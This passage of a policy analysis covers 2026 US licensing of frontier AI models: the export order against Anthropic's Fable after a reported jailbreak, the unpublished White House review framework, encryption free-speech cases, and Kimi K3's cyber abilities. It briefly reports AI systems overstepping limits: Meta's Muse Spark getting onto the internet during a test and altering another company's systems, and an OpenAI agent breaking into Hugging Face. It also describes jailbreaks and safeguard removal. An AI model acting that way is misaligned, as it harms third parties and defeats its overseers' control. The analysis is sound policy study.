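Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers reported. A more skilled attacker might have used the same jailbreak to unlock abilities that the other models lacked. But if Anthropic is right about the abilities in the report, an attacker who lost access to Fable on June 12 could have gotten the same help from another model that night.

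### What the shutdown cost other people

Anthropic said it had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and nobody had accused the great majority of them of wrongdoing. Businesses that had built the model into their products lost it on a Friday evening without warning. They could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, but they would have to retest their software with the replacement.

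Serving only Americans would not have fully protected these businesses. A law-firm alert, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, warns that a corporate user could itself make a deemed export if its foreign employees or contractors used a restricted model, or if its software automatically passed on their requests. A bank with one programmer on a work visa would have had to deny that programmer access to the model and keep it out of every internal tool the programmer used.

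The order was intended to keep a hacking tool from adversaries, but some of the people who lost access were using it to defend computer systems. Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. On June 30, more than two weeks after the shutdown, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos to more of its partners, including foreign ones.

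The rule initially barred engineers who were neither citizens nor permanent residents from the model that the government wanted Anthropic to fix. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that a ban on foreign nationals also bars most engineers at American AI companies from their own models, because up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading developers were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents.

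Graylin and Rosenwasser's more important claim is that foreign customers learned from the shutdown not to depend on American models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. They present the release as a response to the order. No company can train such a model in a day, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and advertising. But a business that has just lost a model has a good reason to keep its own copy of one that no government can switch off. If many businesses do so, enforcing a license against closed models will push some users toward models that the license does not cover.

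### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos. The company had planned an open launch but began with a limited preview at the government's request. It gave about 20 vetted partners access (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*) and told the government who they were.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, then examined the model. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On July 7, Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that Commerce had approved a broad launch. Reuters covered the Axios report in *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* but could not immediately verify it. By July 8, the clearance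 was widely reported and OpenAI had set the public launch for July 9.

OpenAI cooperated with the arrangement but objected to it. In AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026), the company says such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. OpenAI said it was working with the government on a repeatable process for later releases.

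OpenAI's legal position differed from Anthropic's because OpenAI described a request, and neither it nor the government announced a license requirement for GPT-5.6. In principle, OpenAI could have refused. But it had watched the government shut down a competitor's best product two weeks earlier, and it was preparing its own stock market listing. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the delay settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic or adopted a policy for the whole industry.

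### The charge of licensing without a statute

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that these events created a licensing system. Conner argues that the president now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. Congress never explicitly granted him this power, and the administration has not published the rules. It reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August and kept that secret too. Conner sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer considering not taking part.

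Conner's main worry is abuse. A president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, and Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government is acting for safety reasons or retaliating against a company.

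Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. He thinks the executive branch sometimes needs to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits.

The public learned the administration's reasons mostly from David Sacks, its former AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a jailbreak that could turn Fable into a cyber weapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases,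 because no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Some of the later evidence favors Anthropic. The company says government testers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although the testers' view comes only through Anthropic. But Anthropic built a better classifier within 18 days of the order. If the company had declined an earlier request for a fix, as Sacks says, officials had some reason to think a request alone would not be enough.

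"De facto licensing" describes the outcome for both companies fairly well, but the evidence is more direct for Anthropic, which faced an explicit license requirement. For OpenAI, the claim depends on an inference about why the company agreed to wait, and it may also have wanted good relations with an important customer and regulator. The system covered only two American developers of closed models, and officials dealt with them case by case. A developer with similar abilities had no published threshold for judging whether it would be next.

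Anthropic and its critics in government disagree less about the principle than their dispute suggests. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a process would have forced Commerce to defend its claim that Fable was more dangerous than the models it did not restrict. But full disclosure could have given attackers a working jailbreak before Anthropic had fixed it, so a court would probably need to hear some of the evidence in private.

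## The White House review framework that leaves out open models

While the Commerce Department dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI one at a time, the White House was writing the voluntary framework that Trump's June 2 order called for. Officials showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia on August 4, 2026, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The framework keeps the order's 30-day limit on early government access but doesn't apply to open-weight models.

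### What officials showed the companies

The White House has not published the framework, so the public knows it only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* reports that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Under the June order, the threshold for coverage is also secret. Officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company that wasn't invited to the meetings can't tell whether its next model would qualify.

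During the review, the developer would restrict its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, rather than early versions. This makes the tests more relevant but leaves little time to fix a serious problem, especially one that requires retraining.

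*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption for open models. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Many companies with less advanced closed models will probably fall outside it too. That leaves a handful of American developers, any of which can decline to take part. The framework itself gives officials no power to stop a release, although a developer that declines has to consider what happened to Anthropic in June.

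### Whether officials have extended it

The exemption may not be permanent. At the same August 4 meeting, officials said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to people who spoke to Mitchell for *SCOOP* (2026). Some in the industry complained that they had received little guidance, while others said the framework was meant to change as the technology developed.

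As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have announced an extension. It could have changed the framework without telling the public, since the text was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed a freedom-of-information request for the text in August. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also wanted it published. She adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, though Meta and Nvidia, which attended, both publish open models.

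A separate agreement now covers some of these developers. On September 29, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the one-page, voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its commitments, which include outside audits and internal monitoring of models during training and deployment. The signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could examine an open model before Meta publishes it, but Meta would choose and pay the auditor, and no official would have to approve the release.

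### Reasons for leaving open models out

The administration has not publicly explained the exemption, but its defenders outside government have offered three main reasons. One is that nobody can withdraw published weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favor of openness, concedes this. It is a good reason not to promise a recall, and it may explain the sentence about models that developers have already released. But if a release can't be undone, there is more reason to review the model beforehand, while the developer still has the only copy.

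Another reason is that many of the best open models come from China, and a voluntary framework gives Chinese developers no reason to cooperate. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The administration has considered separate measures against Chinese models, such as making American hosts liable for security breaches. If officials reviewed only American open models, those models would wait up to 30 days while Chinese competitors could be released immediately. The delay would matter, but it is modest for a model that took months to train. The exemption also puts developers of closed American models at a disadvantage, because they face a review that their Chinese competitors avoid.

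The third reason is that open models are useful, and the United States has an interest in Americans making them. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Chinese developers have become the default source of open models, largely because their models are cheap. Any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, and competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. The paper also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones. If a review discouraged American developers from publishing weights, more businesses might rely on the less secure models.

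Open models also let a hospital or bank inspect and adapt the software it depends on, and keep its data on its own machines. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to an essay in AI Frontiers. The essay argues that uncertain legal duties burden open developers most, because they can't control their models after release or promise how people will use them.

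Lobbying probably played a part as well. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The campaign was aimed at proposals to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, not at the exemption. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meeting. Nvidia publishes open models and sells the chips that run them, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that Huang asked for this exemption or that his visit decided it.

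### Publishing weights as a business choice

MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models, but he thinks they should go through the same risk review as closed ones. He argues that whether to publish a model's weights is a business decision, and that this decision doesn't make the model any safer.

He illustrates this with Meta. Its Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the breach on August 5, almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model. It also planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If both versions count as state of the art, the framework would invite Meta to submit 1.1 for review but not 1.2, even though Meta could shut down only 1.1 after a similar accident.

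The Meta example also shows a problem with the definition. Every model is closed before release, so whether the framework covers it depends on what the developer says it will do. A company might avoid the review by saying that it will publish the weights, then change its mind. Or it might sell access for six months before publishing them, as part of a staged release. A rule that covered every sufficiently capable model before its first release would avoid these problems.

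MacCarthy's position has a precedent in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023). Harris, a former Meta employee, set out to design special rules for open models and concluded that nearly all of them made sense for closed models too, though closed developers could comply more easily. He also wanted a pause on new open releases until removing a model's safeguards cost almost as much as training a similar model. Few if any open models would pass that test today, because safety training can be undone with so little fine-tuning, so a rule that nominally applied to everyone would in effect ban capable open models.

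Anyone can strip out an open model's safeguards after its release, so reviewers should test the model without them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked an altered Chinese open model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. His test doesn't establish that the instructions would work, but a government laboratory with the right experts could find that out before a model's release. Testing without safeguards answers the common objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because its safeguards can be removed. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak because the provider of a closed model can watch how customers fine-tune it and close their accounts, and distillation produces a different model that may be less capable.

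Regulators would still need a way to keep a failed model out of circulation. MacCarthy would ban it and enforce the ban through hosts such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. He compares this with gun control, which saves lives even though some criminals still get guns. A ban would keep a dangerous model out of most ordinary businesses, but the comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a gun, can be copied for free. Harris describes a case from before 2024 in which Hugging Face took down GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained to produce hate speech. People had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still available elsewhere. The ban would be much easier to enforce if a model failed its review before anyone outside the company had a copy.

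### How a review could work for an American open-weight developer

Before it publishes a model's weights, an American open-weight developer is as easy to regulate as Anthropic was in June, and officials could ask it for 30 days of access, as they do for closed models. Four parts of the review would need to change.

1. The testers would have to examine the model as a capable attacker would use it. They would remove its safeguards, fine-tune it on relevant material and connect it to other software. For a closed model, testing the product that customers will actually use tells them more.
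2. The developer could not rely on remedies that require control of the servers. Anthropic regained permission to sell Fable partly by adding a classifier, but a person running downloaded weights can simply leave a classifier out. An open-weight developer would have to remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain, publish a weaker version or keep the model closed.
3. The result would have to be close to final. Officials could not withdraw the model later, so they would have to be more confident before they agreed to its release.
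4. Small developers would need help with the security rules. A large company can isolate a model and log everyone who touches it, but a university group whose members work in several countries may have no secure facility.

Even a review that could not block a release would be of some use. Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start in preparing for new models, since nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe. That head start is at least as valuable for an open model. If testers found that an open model could break into common industrial equipment, the manufacturer would have up to 30 days to prepare a fix before attackers could download the model. With a closed model, the provider could also block such requests while the manufacturer worked.

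Supporters of open models have already accepted much of this. AI Frontiers says governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before a frontier release, and could require developers to share the findings with a government testing body and document their decision. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading companies publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations, in exchange for antitrust protection when the companies cooperate on security. A model that failed would presumably stay closed, so the evaluation would resemble a license, but only for companies that accepted the deal.

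The review would therefore be practical for a company like Meta. It would not cover foreign developers or, as long as it stayed voluntary, an American developer determined to publish. But any domestic review would have those gaps, and they are weak reasons to exempt the American developers whom officials can easily reach.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration had already tried to require export licenses for closed weights but not published ones. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a license to export certain closed weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

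The rule excluded all published weights because the Commerce Department judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. The exclusion probably exempted few or no models that the threshold would otherwise have covered. Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or 38 percent of the threshold.

A second exclusion, which could have mattered more, exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download. The logic is sound, but the exemption made the license's coverage depend on companies outside the license. Each time someone published a better open model, the government would have lost control of more closed ones, and a single open model at the frontier would have exempted nearly all of them.

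The license requirement never operated in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The 2026 framework keeps the distinction between open and closed models but replaces the mandatory license with a voluntary review. It also concerns releases inside the United States, where the Diffusion Rule did not require permission to publish or sell a model.

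### Bernstein and the encryption licenses

Making the review of open models mandatory would raise a free speech question under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official gives permission. If publishing a model's weights is a form of speech, requiring a license to publish them could be a prior restraint.

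The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it together with its human-readable source code. The Arms Export Control Act let the president list military goods that nobody could export without a license, and the list then included encryption software. Publishing the code where foreigners could read it could count as an export.

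Bernstein sued. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), he complained that he was not free to teach Snuffle, present it at conferences, or publish it in journals or online discussion groups. In 1996, a federal district court ruled that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that result two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain scientific ideas to each other. It also objected that licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline, and little court review.

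The panel limited its ruling to source code. It expressly left open whether machine-readable object code is protected, because Bernstein's case did not involve any, though Mark and Scher read the decision as denying that protection. The open question matters for AI because model weights look more like object code than like anything Bernstein wrote.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. By then, strong encryption was widely available abroad, and American software companies complained that they were losing customers because of the controls. In January 2000, before the larger panel ruled, the Commerce Department let people post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they notified the government. The Supreme Court never considered the question, and *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

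Rulings from two other appeals courts remain in place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The government told him he could export the printed chapter containing the code but needed a license for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be expressive but upheld an order barring a website from posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did.

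These cases partly support both sides of the argument about open models. They make it hard to claim that software is never speech, but they also suggest that a court may let the government restrict a program because of what it does, as long as the government isn't trying to suppress an idea.

### Whether a license for weights would survive in court

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. A frontier model can have trillions of weights, and engineers don't discuss them one by one the way cryptographers discussed the encryption program Snuffle. Weights instruct a machine and don't convey ideas between people. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design can be expressive even though the law may freely regulate its elevator shafts and fire exits.

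The argument is plausible, but if it depends only on whether people can read the numbers, it would also exclude digital music files, even though the First Amendment plainly protects the songs in them. The better distinction is that a musician chose the notes to express something, while no engineer chose the individual weights. Even so, a researcher who publishes weights so others can check an experiment is doing something close to what Bernstein did. Mark and Scher also think the Constitution probably protects text that people use a model to write. A court might therefore ask whether a license for the model burdens its users' speech, even if the weights are not speech.

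Mark and Scher believe that a license could survive even if courts did treat weights as speech. Courts presume that a direct ban on publishing particular information is unconstitutional and allow it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They are more willing to accept a licensing process with procedural safeguards. Congress would still have to authorize the licensing process clearly, because courts are reluctant to let an agency claim such an important power on its own.

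The same analysis implies that a license for weights would not cover the methods used to produce them. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model. A developer refused permission to publish its weights could probably still publish its training methods, and a well-funded group abroad could use them to build a similar model. Few groups could afford to do this for a frontier model, so publishing the methods would spread the capability more slowly than publishing the weights.

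Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any license for them. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the license years after developers and officials began relying on it. Judging by *Bernstein*, the protections should include published criteria, a firm deadline and quick access to a judge. The August framework already has a 30-day limit. But if Congress made the framework mandatory for open models without changing anything else, officials would apply a secret threshold and undefined terms, which would give them much the same discretion that the Ninth Circuit panel objected to in 1999.

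## Kimi K3 and open-weight models from outside the United States

A license for model weights could meet all of those constitutional requirements and still not apply to Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. In *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), Beijing's city government called K3 the world's largest open model. People could use K3 only on Moonshot's servers until the company published the weights on July 27, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI hardware. American agencies could not have blocked the release, and they cannot reverse it now.

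### What Moonshot released

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Moonshot AI's description of the model on Hugging Face. Most of the network consists of 896 small parts called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token (a word or part of one). It therefore uses only about 104 billion parameters per token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

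Moonshot had a practical reason to publish the weights. Within days of the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, companies with more servers could offer the model to other users. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks American limits on chip exports have unintentionally encouraged this approach, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. If he is right, chip controls have led Chinese developers to publish more weights, which are harder to control than chips.

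Companies can use K3 internally for free. But Graham and Xu note in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the terms of use require a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling K3 as a cloud service.

### How K3 compares with closed models

Moonshot published scores for K3 next to those of the leading American models. These are some of them, in percent:

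| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Expert exam, without tools (HLE-Full) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Research problems in physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| Long programming projects (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
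| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

K3 roughly matches the best closed models on some tests and clearly trails them on others. Moonshot chose the tests and ran several itself. Some comparisons reflect safeguards as well as ability. On the long programming projects, Fable's safeguards triggered a fallback on 35 percent of the tasks, which Moonshot admits may have lowered Fable's score. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks on Moonshot's own coding test.

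Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 ranked fourth in the world on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report that K3 is a little behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. According to The Decoder, K3 costs an average of $0.94 per task, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 but about half as much as Opus 4.8 at $1.80.

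The gap is much wider in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined K3 together. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test with 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The hardest step is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable models managed this in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did.

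The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model before it, and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

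These results may understate how useful K3 is to a criminal. The testers switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so it could be more useful to an attacker than a more capable model that refuses.

### How far open models trail, and what the delay buys

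Analysts measure the gap between open and closed models in months by finding an older closed model with a score similar to the open model's and counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. UK AISI puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks, and Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found the gap had shrunk during the year.

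Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks K3 is at least four months behind, and his best guess is six. Ball gave a similar estimate in July, comparing K3 with the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz also suspects that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical work, so the real gap may be longer.

The cyber figure needs particular caution because tests are easier than real attacks. UK AISI and CAISI note that their simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. An average can also hide the most dangerous abilities. K3 never ran its own code on the target in the Chrome test, so nobody yet knows how many months open models trail on that step.

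A lead of four to seven months leaves enough time for some precautions but not others. Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw in widely used software on the day of its release. If the software's maker takes one month to write a fix and customers take three months to install it, they finish by the time an open model with the same ability appears four months later. If hospitals and factories need a year to install the fix, attackers have nine months to exploit the flaw when the lag is four months, or six months when it is seven. Laws and new screening systems for synthetic DNA would usually take even longer.

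A 30-day licensing review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, unless defenders get access to the model during the review. The loss could be smaller if open-weight developers depend on distilling closed models after their release, because the review would then delay those developers too.

### Safeguards on downloaded models

In May 2026, the Financial Times published a test in which removing the safeguards from open models took only minutes. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models, but added that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

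Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that still work after someone alters the model. The most promising approach is still to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data, and the resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text.

Those models had 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as K3, so the results may not hold for a frontier model. Filtering is also better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave papers on pathogens out of the training data without making the model much worse at most tasks, but attacking software requires much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

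In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that technical safeguards could make open models safer if governments also set standards and prepared society for misuse. But a licensing authority could require such safeguards only from developers that have to apply for a license, and Moonshot does not have to.

### The allegation that Chinese developers copied American models

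American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of building their models partly by distillation. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which in October 2026 reported industrial-scale attempts to extract abilities from its Claude models through automated requests (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The requests targeted reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, which are especially useful for training another model.

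Anthropic is well placed to detect distillation because it can see who sends suspicious requests, but it also competes with the companies it accuses. Even a complete record of the requests would show only what a developer collected, not how much that material contributed to its finished model.

Distillation from Claude probably helped K3, but nobody outside Moonshot can say by how much. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly part of the explanation for K3's results, but nowhere near all of it. According to The Decoder, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone." The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write attacks, so their outputs would contain few examples to learn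 from. But K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on less security work.

If open-weight developers rely heavily on the outputs of closed models, licensing could slow them down even if they never apply for a license, because a license for a closed model could require its developer to detect and block distillation. Anthropic has already stopped users from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, which makes reasoning harder to extract, and has strengthened the separation between its models. Such measures will have less effect if Chinese developers' progress comes mostly from their own talent and research.

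Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes an April draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga. The bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions against them.

### The debate in Washington

K3 revived an older proposal to restrict Chinese models in the United States. According to The Week's *AI*, officials had considered an order in 2025 that would let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that after the launch Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in violation of export controls.

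Ball argued that open models discourage investment in frontier development and could lead to "full AI communism", with governments supplying AI as a public service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. Ball's employer sells closed models, so free open models threaten its business.

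Opponents of restrictions also have commercial interests. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told officials that restrictions would weaken American startups that use the models without stopping the models from spreading. Cheap models save these startups a lot of money. Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI for lawyers, built its Tenet model on K3, according to Chen (2026), *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

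The strongest argument against a ban is that people in other countries would still have the model. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) adds that defenders would lose a tool. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response when an OpenAI agent broke into the company's systems in July. A ban would therefore do little against foreign hackers and might hamper their American targets. It makes more sense as a way to keep government data out of unreliable software or to deny Moonshot revenue.

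By mid-October, the administration had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, according to Zhou. It then turned to the resources those developers need, and on November 15 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips in other countries. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies were cracking down at the same time on methods Chinese developers had long relied on. Moonshot estimates the time between its major releases could double, and its next model, Kimi K4, may slip to 2027, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). As of early December, the administration does not appear to have banned the use of Chinese weights.

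### What governments can require of the developer

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. They work best when applied to the developer before it publishes a model, but the US government cannot order Moonshot to do anything. It can only make Moonshot's work harder by denying it chips, money or access to American models. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would require Americans to get a license before sending it covered technology. Listing alone would not stop them from using Moonshot's published weights.

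China's government can stop a model's release. On October 16, its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 would be banned from export and 26 would require a license. While the ministry considers the final list, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance. ChinaTalk thinks officials want the data to help them decide what to license.

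The draft would cover core technology from some of the most capable models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists three thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten models. It is unclear whether a model would have to meet one or all three. The ministry says foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The public comment period ended on November 15.

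K3 has more than two trillion parameters, but its training may not have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Training usually takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token of data. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, but 160 trillion tokens is several times what developers of open models have typically reported. Later stages of training add some computation. Even so, the 10²⁶ threshold, which the American bill of 2025 also uses, could miss a model that ranks fourth in the world.

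An export license for open weights would differ from one for chips because a developer that posts a file publicly cannot choose who receives it. Just Security argues that American proposals would end open access because developers would have to check their customers' identities. If China requires licenses for its best models, it will have to either approve publication to the whole world or prevent it. Its aim might be to protect its technology and bargaining power, with little regard for misuse. The effect on American coverage would still be large, because China would be licensing developers that the United States cannot.

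### Download sites

An American law could require Hugging Face to remove K3. Moonshot's page also links to ModelScope, a download site run by the Chinese company Alibaba, which could ignore that law. The files are large, at 1.56 terabytes, but downloading them takes only about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

Removal would still discourage businesses that want a familiar source and clear terms of use. Without a copy on a well-known site, people who kept looking would find it harder to check that a file is what Moonshot released, and an unofficial copy may have had its safeguards stripped or malicious behavior added.

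Hosts could also agree to hold very large new models for a short security test before offering them for download. But a developer that didn't want to wait could publish elsewhere, and the test would then delay only the American copies.

### Who can run K3

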